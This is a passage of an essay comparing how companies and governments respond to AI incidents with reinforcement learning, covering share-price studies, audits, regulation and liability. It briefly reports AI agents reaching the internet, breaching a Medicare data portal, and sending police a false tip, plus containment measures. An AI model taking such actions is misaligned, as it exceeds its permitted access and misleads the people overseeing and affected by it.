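Adding up several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. Averaging over many companies then cancels much of the unrelated news that moved each share.

Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% that the market moves. On the day of a scandal, the market falls by 1% and the share by 4.2%. The expected return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3%. If the company was worth $200 billion, the estimated loss from the scandal is $6 billion.

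The abnormal return resembles the r − b of the update rule because it measures how far the news surprised investors. It leaves out the losses they expected, since the price they paid already allowed for some chance of a scandal. But the b in the update rule should be what managers expected, which may be quite different from what investors expected.

### Conflicting estimates

Few event studies cover AI incidents. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, and *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examined five US firms. Studies of cyberattacks have much larger samples and cover a similar situation, in which a company's technology fails and the press reports it. In addition to the study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, *Reassessing the market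 impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) used newswire headlines to study incidents from 2012 to 2022.

| Study | Events | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 120 AI service failures | Negative |
| Durongkadej and colleagues | AI incidents at five US banks and financial firms | −21.04% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 reports of cyberattacks | −0.15% on the day, −0.30% over three days |
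| Maréchal and colleagues | Cyber incidents reported by newswires | −0.89%, not statistically significant after corrections |

The 21% loss is implausible as a typical figure. With only five firms, a single disaster can produce an average near that size. If four firms had lost nothing and the fifth had lost its entire value, the average would be −20%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, but this effect on bystanders is little evidence of how much the firm at fault loses.

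Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali estimated the average loss on the day of the report at $309 million by multiplying −0.15% by the companies' average market value, about $206 billion. Very large companies raise that average (the largest was worth $2.3 trillion), and the calculation assumes that they lose the same percentage as the other companies. Song and colleagues found that small firms lost proportionally more after AI failures. If the same is true of cyberattacks, $309 million is too high.

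The more serious dispute is over whether the average differs from zero. Without corrections, Maréchal and colleagues also find a highly significant loss, totaling $277 billion over the period. They correct for two biases. Share prices swing more widely around an incident than in the calm months before it, so a test based on the calm months overstates how precise the average is. The incidents are also not independent, because attackers tend to hit similar companies and one attack can move the whole market. After these corrections, the average loss is no longer statistically significant.

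The result of Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali looks vulnerable to the same objection. The usual test divides the average by its standard error, and a result beyond about ±1.96 counts as significant. Their three-day average was −0.303%, the standard deviation across reports was 3.801%, and

−0.303 / (3.801 / √776) = −2.22

which is exactly the value they give. This formula treats the 776 reports as independent. An average correlation of only about 0.0004 between them would be enough to bring the result below the threshold.

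A penalty can exist even when a study's estimate of it isn't statistically significant. The estimate by Maréchal and colleagues is three times as large as the one they cast doubt on, and they still found clear losses averaging 1.3%, or about $1.9 billion, for data breaches, and losses of 5.2% for incidents at health companies. They found no clear losses for ransomware, where attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Investors seem to react mainly when a company has exposed other people's data, and those people can complain and sue.

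Song and colleagues also found that share prices fell most after AI failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This roughly fits the pattern in securities filings, where companies name a harm mainly when it can hurt the company itself. Customers who get wrong answers can leave, but the people an unfair system disadvantages are often not its customers. They also found larger losses in more recent years, so investors had apparently not grown used to AI failures, even if newspapers had.

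The choice of benchmark can also distort the result, especially with AI news. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economics consultancy Brattle, points out that AI news about one company can move its whole industry. If a scandal lowers a developer's share price by 5% and the industry index by 2%, a study that uses this index as its benchmark finds a loss of about 3%.

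### What investors expected, and what managers can learn

Several of these findings make more sense if surprise drives the reaction. In the cyberattack data, companies lost 0.79% over three days when the attack was their first, but only 0.14% when it was a repeat, which is indistinguishable from zero. Companies with stronger data-privacy policies lost more, presumably because investors had trusted them. (The companies that suffer repeated attacks may also be larger, so the comparison between first and later attacks is not a clean one.)

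Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (2026), found that share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. A warning in the filings lowers investors' baseline, so the incident surprises them less. However, companies that disclose risks may differ in other ways, which could account for some of the effect.

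Investors can impose part of the penalty before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance record, over the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The low scorers' shares did worse by 4 percentage points, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The difference lay mostly in the social part of the score, particularly data privacy and security. An event study of a later incident at one of these companies would miss that loss.

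It is doubtful that managers can learn anything from the share price. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, the average effect over three days was about a twelfth of the standard deviation, and individual outcomes ranged from −28% to +33%. By the same formula, a company would need more than 600 incidents before an average effect of that size stood out from the noise, and no company has that many. If managers do learn anything from share prices, it is probably from the rare collapse that is too large to mistake for an ordinary bad day.

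Publicity may strengthen the signal. Losses over three days were 0.41% after reports in national or global media and 0.05% after reports in local or minor outlets. Maréchal and colleagues found no effect of the news source, but they compared Reuters, Twitter and other sources by which released the news first, not by the size of their audiences.

All of this concerns listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are private, so they have no daily share price. Their investors can still react by refusing money or demanding changes, but an event study would not detect these reactions.

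### What companies do afterwards

Penalties matter for the comparison with reinforcement learning only if the company's conduct changes. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues counted the responses to 1,060 incidents recorded in the AIAAIC Repository before December 2024. They defined ten kinds of response after reading a sample of 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to find these in the incident summaries and linked articles. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of the responses it classified and on 79% of its judgments about who had acted.

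When the responses are grouped by purpose, 54% of incidents led to acknowledgement and 47% to attribution of responsibility. Only 25% led to any remedy and 20% to any reform.

| Purpose | Response | Share of incidents | Share where an AI company took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public outcry | 9.0% | – |
| Acknowledgement | Statement by the party responsible | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 33.7% | 6.8% |
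| Attribution | Legal action begun | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Remedy | Punishment, such as a fine or dismissal | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Remedy | Compensation | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Remedy | Content removed or product recalled | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Reform | Change to the AI system's design | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Reform | Product or feature discontinued | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Reform | Change of law or internal rules | 7.5% | 2.7% |

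Most of this table describes reactions, or a company's defence against them. Design changes and discontinued products come closest to an update in the developer's behaviour, and together they occurred in at most 15% of incidents. LinkedIn, for instance, changed a name-prediction algorithm to reduce its gender bias, and FaceApp, a photo-editing app, withdrew a "hot" filter that critics called racist. Companies issued statements far more often, and in many of them they conceded nothing. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its driving system, it published the vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

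The 20% reform figure overstates what developers learned, since it includes new laws. It may also leave out some of what they learned, because a company can repair a system without telling a journalist. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that withdrawn features sometimes reappear in modified form and that companies have no obligation to explain or sustain such decisions. Removing content and recalling a product are especially weak evidence of learning, because they can stop one harm without removing its cause.

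Popchanovska and colleagues describe the same stage differently, based on the 6,893 entries in which they could classify at least one response. They started from an existing list of safety measures, such as testing, monitoring and staged release. The list did not cover much of what news articles reported, so they added restrictions on a system or its use, action by courts and regulators, payments and market restrictions, and denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, contained at least one of these added types.

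Denial accounted for 288 of about 24,000 labels, or 1.2%. That seems very low given how common defensive statements are, but the definition is strict. The label applied only if the responsible party publicly and explicitly rejected responsibility, denied the harm or refused to act, or if the article reported that the party had stayed silent or delayed. Disputing technical details while fixing the product did not count. Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as an obstacle in a control system because it delays the information that regulators and courts need before they can act.

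The method probably misses many late changes. Each entry relies on one article, usually the first the database linked to the incident, and first articles appear before most lawsuits end or redesigns ship. A second language model checked a sample and judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to their articles. Most of the errors dropped a qualification, which could turn "the company said it would" into "the company did".

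Neither count shows that a reaction caused a change. An incident that provokes both a lawsuit and a redesign may have been serious enough that engineers would have redesigned the product without the lawsuit. To separate the effect of the reaction from that of the incident, researchers need to compare similar companies, only some of which faced the reaction.

### What a lawsuit adds

Lawsuits should change developers more than bad press does, because a court can make a company pay even if it ignores its critics. Xiao and colleagues found legal action in 176 incidents. Affected users brought it in 84 of these, advocacy groups in 44 and regulators in 23. Most cases were slow, and few had ended by the time of the study, so in a reinforcement learning model, discounting would reduce the effect of any penalty.

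The sums also differ enormously. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, the US Federal Trade Commission secured a $5 billion fine against Facebook and an order binding it for 20 years. The delivery company DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices. A Milan court ordered Google to pay a businessman €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that cases brought by regulators are far more likely than private ones to have concrete consequences.

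Some orders tell a company what to do as well as penalising it. The Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, a deployer, from using face recognition for five years and required new safeguards. An order like this resembles a labeled example in supervised learning, because it specifies the required action. A fine is more like a reward signal in reinforcement learning, because the company has to work out for itself what it should have done. If Rite Aid stops using face recognition, its compliance doesn't show what it would choose to do once the ban ends.

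The timing of a company's announcement can also mislead. Popchanovska and colleagues record that after a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, the company said it had recruited new leaders for trust and safety and for content policy, along with more safety engineers. New staff are better evidence of an update than an apology is, but the company may have recruited them before the lawsuit, perhaps because it expected one.

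Shareholders also sue, usually claiming that a company misled them. Brattle cites a count by Stanford Law School's clearinghouse in which AI cases made up more than 40% of the 2025 securities class actions classed as "current trend" cases. These suits may well change what companies tell investors, but they penalise misleading statements, so a developer could avoid another suit by describing a dangerous product accurately.

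### Naming companies whose face analysis failed

The closest thing to an experiment on publicity began in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, a paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published the results.

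In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three programs on the same photographs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
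| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them, as predicted. The comparison also includes unpenalised companies, which most case studies lack. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so the table shows that they were behind at the end but not how much they had changed. The named companies also knew about the test by then and could prepare for it.

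A follow-up partly fills this gap, because Amazon had become a named company by then. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues report October 2019 tests of programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of lighter or darker skin with male or female, and five tasks instead of one. The figures below are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between each program's best and worst groups.

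| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Before auditors named Amazon, its program misclassified the gender of almost a third of darker-skinned women. Afterwards it was nearly perfect on the same task, while Clarifai, which no auditor had criticised, still had a gap of 19 points. The size of Amazon's improvement is uncertain because the audits used different photographs, and pictures of celebrities may be easier to classify. Still, the companies that had faced public criticism did well at two different times on the task their critics had tested.

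Both had gaps of about 29 points on age, and darker-skinned women were the worst-served group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

The update rule can describe this if the developer has more than one adjustable number. Let the probability that a company releases a product without checking it for skin-type gaps be

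p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + v))

where w is a habit that the whole company shares and v belongs to a single task. Both start at 0, so p is 0.5 for every task. Now a public audit of the gender task brings the same penalty as in the first worked example, with a reward of −4 against an expected +1 and a learning rate of 0.5. If the company adjusts both numbers, each falls by 1.25. The probability of an unchecked release drops to 0.08 for gender and also, because w is shared, to 0.22 for age. If it adjusts only v, the probability for gender falls to 0.22, while for age it stays at 0.5. The company has learned to check its gender classifier, but not to check its products.

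The 2019 results look more like those of the company that adjusted only v, but they aren't conclusive. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so they may have been even larger then. Age is also harder than gender for every program to guess. And Clarifai, which had not been audited, had a smaller age gap than the companies that auditors had named, perhaps because it was right only 55% of the time overall and had less accuracy to lose. Still, large gaps remained in the products of companies that had shown they could close one.

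Since then, several developers have given up parts of the business. Popchanovska and colleagues list several technology companies that decided in 2020 to stop selling face recognition to the police. They did so amid mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits can only partly explain their decisions. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features that guess a person's age, gender and emotional state. This removed the age gap along with the product, a broader change than repairing one classifier. But the announcement came four years after the first audit, and too much else had happened by then to credit the audit with the change.

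### Publishing what was already public

Audits produce new information, which makes it hard to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of telling a company about a fault. A study of American mines avoids this problem. A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where they appeared and who was likely to read them.

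*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. After the change, safety citations at the affected mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the others. Output per worker also fell slightly, which suggests that the owners put effort into safety rather than just recording fewer accidents.

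This is some of the best evidence that outside attention changes what a company does, but it fits the simple learning rule less well than it first appears. The owners did not need their share price to fall before they acted, and the prospect of investors reading the figures may have been enough. The event studies suggest the same thing, since the average penalty they find is too small and too noisy for anyone to learn much from.

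Allmendinger and colleagues cite the mine study when they argue for more public disclosure of AI incidents, but its findings may not fully apply to AI. Mine inspectors count injuries and citations in much the same way at every mine, so investors can compare mine owners. AI developers have no common way of counting incidents, and a developer that had to publish its incidents might record fewer of them.

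### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice paused part of its work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the rules that followed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another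 before public release.

After a model reached the internet, OpenAI stopped training and then removed live internet access from training. The incident very likely caused this change, because the remedy matches the failure so closely. The incident happened in OpenAI's own research, so the company could learn from it without pressure from the press, customers or courts. This counts against the idea that developers change only when outsiders penalise them.

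The wider rules are harder to explain. Safety cases and staged reviews apply to far more than internet access, so if OpenAI carries them out, it will have generalised in a way that the face-analysis companies apparently did not. It may have drawn a general lesson from a narrow failure, and it may also have been answering its critics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, and that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could equally have been preparing for new laws it expected. The dates fit all three explanations.

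Share prices cannot show why OpenAI adopted these rules, and its own account is a poor guide because a company has good reason to present a forced change as voluntary. Internal records would be better evidence if they showed when staff first proposed each rule and what they feared would happen without it, as would the behaviour of rival developers that had no such incident. The most useful evidence may take longer to arrive. OpenAI lost training time to the pauses, and strict containment will continue to burden it. If it keeps the rules despite this through a long period without scandals or political pressure, outside reaction was probably not what kept them in place.

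## How governments respond by changing the rules

When a regulator fines a company under an existing law, the fine is part of the company's reward. A parliament that passes a new law either changes the reward function, which sets how much reward each action earns in each situation, or removes an action altogether. The owners of a video app could do the same by scoring videos on a user survey instead of watch-time, or by deleting a category of videos.

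### Fines, bans, reporting duties and liability

A fine under an existing law changes a company's conduct only if the fine matters to the company. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition built on photographs from the internet, €30.5 million. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France had already fined Clearview, and the Dutch authority said the company did not seem to have changed its behaviour. The authority said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible, which would penalise the people who make the decisions.

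A ban removes an action from the developer's options. Suppose a developer releases an untested product with probability 0.5, releases a tested one with probability 0.3, and holds the product back with probability 0.2. If untested releases become impossible, the other two options keep their relative proportions and rise to 0.6 and 0.4. But the developer hasn't learned to prefer untested releases any less, so their probability returns to 0.5 when the ban ends. A penalty leaves untested releases possible and lowers the developer's preference for them, though never to zero.

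Few legal bans remove an action in this strict sense. The EU's AI Act punishes prohibited practices with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can still break the ban and risk the fine, so the ban amounts to a large negative reward multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Rules for medicines come closer to removing an action, because a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug.

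Reporting duties change the chance that a harm leads to a penalty, but not the available actions or the size of the fines. With the earlier figures and a 10% chance of a penalty, releasing a harmful product earns 2.3 on average, compared with 1 for testing longer. If a reporting duty raises the chance to 40%, releasing earns only 0.2 on average, so testing longer becomes the better choice.

Liability law determines who pays a victim and under what conditions. A court imposes a penalty when it applies the law, while legislators who change those conditions change the reward function for every developer.

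### How an event becomes law

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of when legislators act. Problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. Experts and officials work on favourite proposals for years, often before anyone else cares about the problem. Occasionally an election or a disaster opens a window for legislation, and somebody with a proposal ready presents it as a solution to the current problem. The window soon closes, because attention moves on or because legislators feel they have dealt with the matter.

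Thomas Birkland's study of disasters, *After Disaster* (1997), calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of worse to come, concentrated in one place or group, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. Because of the last condition, officials and industry have little chance to prepare their own version of events before the public finds out. Slow, scattered harms, which rarely get noticed, meet almost none of these conditions.

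Birkland found that similar shocks had quite different results. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for roughly fifteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised shipowners' liability and phased out single-hulled tankers. An established community of engineers and seismologists pressed for safer buildings between earthquakes as well as after them. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and after a hurricane Congress mostly discussed aid. Opponents of nuclear power took the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as proof that reactors were dangerous, while the industry thought it proved that its safety systems worked. The two sides largely blocked each other in Congress, although the regulator and the industry tightened their own procedures.

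The size of the harm alone does not determine whether a government changes the rules. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate because it got 54 votes and needed 60.

Even a law may not have a lasting effect. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the companies that screened airline passengers, and the agency had still not finished the rule in September 2001. Ten weeks after that month's attacks, Congress gave the job of screening passengers to a new federal agency with its own staff and budget, which still does it. Birkland warned in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that many official reports on the "lessons" of a disaster serve mainly to show that somebody is doing something.

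The EU's ban on AI systems that undress people in images fits Kingdon's account well. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, about a month before the Grok scandal, so legislators already had a bill they could add the ban to. The same amendments postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, where no similar scandal had created pressure to act.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

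OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its agent breached the Medicare portal in June during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files on the portal, which holds statistics on Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it in September through a general email address, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

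By Birkland's definition, this was a weak focusing event. It injured nobody, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor, and the company and officials knew about it before the public did. The government's response was still large. On 10 November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent.

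Kingdon's account explains the mismatch better than the size of the harm does. The government was already preparing national AI standards, and *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) treats the breach as support for a campaign that the prime minister was already running. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the breach came amid other hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, which had caused unease well beyond Australia. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes the breach as a "valuable, galvanising opportunity" to fix gaps before something worse happens.

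Here the government performed only one of its two roles. It began rewriting the rules for every developer without having penalised OpenAI, the one responsible. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution, and Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Up to that point, OpenAI's penalty was bad publicity, a public apology and whatever it had to do to keep its promises to Australia.

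The review describes regulation in language close to that of reward design. It says that because the market pushes companies to build more capable systems quickly, "regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety". But it recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting duty with time limits. The November announcement went further, but it was still a plan.

A government also has a credit assignment problem. PM&C criticised OpenAI's slow disclosure, but also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks rather than this kind of incident, so officials did not consider its wider implications early on. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra as well. Ministers said more about the company than about the government. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology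 workers, responded to the plan by asking where the government would find people competent to test the models.

### What voters reward

Kingdon and Birkland explain when a government can act. The action it prefers depends on its reward, which for an elected government includes votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how American voters responded to two kinds of federal spending on natural disasters. Relief pays for damage afterwards, such as farmers' lost crops. Preparedness pays for things like flood barriers, training and planning for earthquakes.

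They used the 3,141 counties of the United States and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election they added up a county's disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending over the previous three years, and then estimated

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. The regression then tests whether a county that got more money than usual also gave the president's party more votes than usual. Spending is measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

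For relief, the coefficient was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained the president's party

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77

percentage points in that county, or about one vote for every $27,000. For preparedness the coefficient was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Preparedness was nevertheless the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting later years, and allowing for interest and for flood barriers wearing out, they estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar. The first-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that gives a range of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low figure exceeds the dollar spent.

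Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Relief averaged $3.05 billion a year and preparedness $195 million. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, and the later figure includes firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism. Relief spending was higher in counties with more damage, but preparedness spending was not. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told the researchers that relief had gained ground partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had concentrated on failures to help victims. Public reaction thus shaped the government's behaviour much as the comparison with reinforcement learning predicts, and it taught the government to favour relief over preparedness, which is the less useful lesson.

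Relief paid directly to individuals earned votes, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term also earned no votes, so short-sightedness is not the best explanation, despite the paper's title. In reinforcement learning terms, what the reward counts explains these results better than discounting does.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that one cannot infer what voters want from election results. In two national surveys, the first of 2,932 adults, they found large majorities for more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as others. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters don't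 hear about prevention because journalists report on relief while a disaster is in the news. They also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

Both findings can be true, because a survey that describes a candidate's record on prevention gives respondents information that real voters lack. A politician learns only from the votes they receive, and an unnoticed flood barrier wins none, whatever voters would have thought of it. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. If voters don't care about prevention, telling them about it will achieve little, but if Gilens and colleagues are right, publicity could correct the politician's reward.

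If the finding also holds for AI, governments will act after visible incidents, favour measures with identifiable beneficiaries, and underfund the dull work of testing and inspection. The ban on undressing apps fits this prediction, since its beneficiaries are easy to picture. Australia's plan for independent testing does not obviously fit, but Healy and Malhotra studied spending, and an announcement costs little. AI incidents also differ from hurricanes because they involve a company's product. A government can win approval by being tough on the company, and much of the cost of new rules falls on companies instead of taxpayers. A fairer test of the prediction would be the regulator's budget in a few years, particularly if there has been no dramatic incident by then.

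### Who must report an incident

In 2025 and 2026, governments have most often responded by requiring incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2026) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York followed in December. China's rule concerns illegal content, while the European and American laws concern safety.

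| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest cases | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
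| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

How much these laws reveal depends on how they define an incident. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would probably not cover an agent that reads non-public health statistics but hurts nobody.

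California's deadline also runs from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Australian breach, and a deadline of this kind does not limit that delay. It may even discourage developers from looking for incidents.

Reporting is also difficult because governments want to use it both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. Wei and Heim studied nine dangerous industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and found that reporting systems meant to do both are rare. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. American aviation solved this by letting pilots and other staff report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps its power to punish. Reporting in aviation can be very thorough.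 In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA's systems.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the temptation to hide an incident can be. Suppose reporting a harm always brings a penalty of 4. Hiding it brings nothing if nobody finds out, and if somebody does, with probability h, it brings the same 4 plus a fine F for concealment. Honesty is cheaper only if

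4 < h × (4 + F)

If one in four hidden incidents is discovered, F has to exceed 12, three times the penalty for the harm itself. For comparison, California caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest developers. The hope in Australia's review is that "collaboration and accountability work together", a combination that Wei and Heim found to be rare.

The US federal government has no general law of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither had much effect. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to immediately disclose any known incidents with "rogue" agents and help repair the damage. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the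 closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate, after a series of nominally voluntary arrangements backed by an implied threat to restrict product releases.

The administration's position shifted back and forth. In September, President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November, he said he did not "mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Competition with China is evidently part of this government's reward, and it counteracts whatever the government learns from incidents. The disclosure order was also an executive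 action, which the White House can drop more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### The argument over strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for any injury the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took. The usual alternative is negligence, under which the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

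*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out the main theoretical difference between the two rules. Suppose a developer earns 2.5 from each release. Testing costs 1 and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, and an accident causes 20 in damage. Suppose also that courts treat testing as reasonable care.

| Developer's average gain from | Untested release | Tested release | No release |
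|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Strict liability, but the developer can pay at most 5 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 |

Negligence and strict liability both leave a developer better off testing than not testing. Under negligence, the developer doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care, so it profits from a product that does more damage than it earns. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it does better not to release the product. The victim also doesn't have to prove what reasonable care would have been at a company whose own engineers may not fully understand the model.

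The last row shows why it might not work, one of the drawbacks Kahn lists. A developer that would go bankrupt before paying in full ignores any damage it cannot pay for, and in this example it goes back to skipping the tests. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers will cover. To get past that limit, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money.

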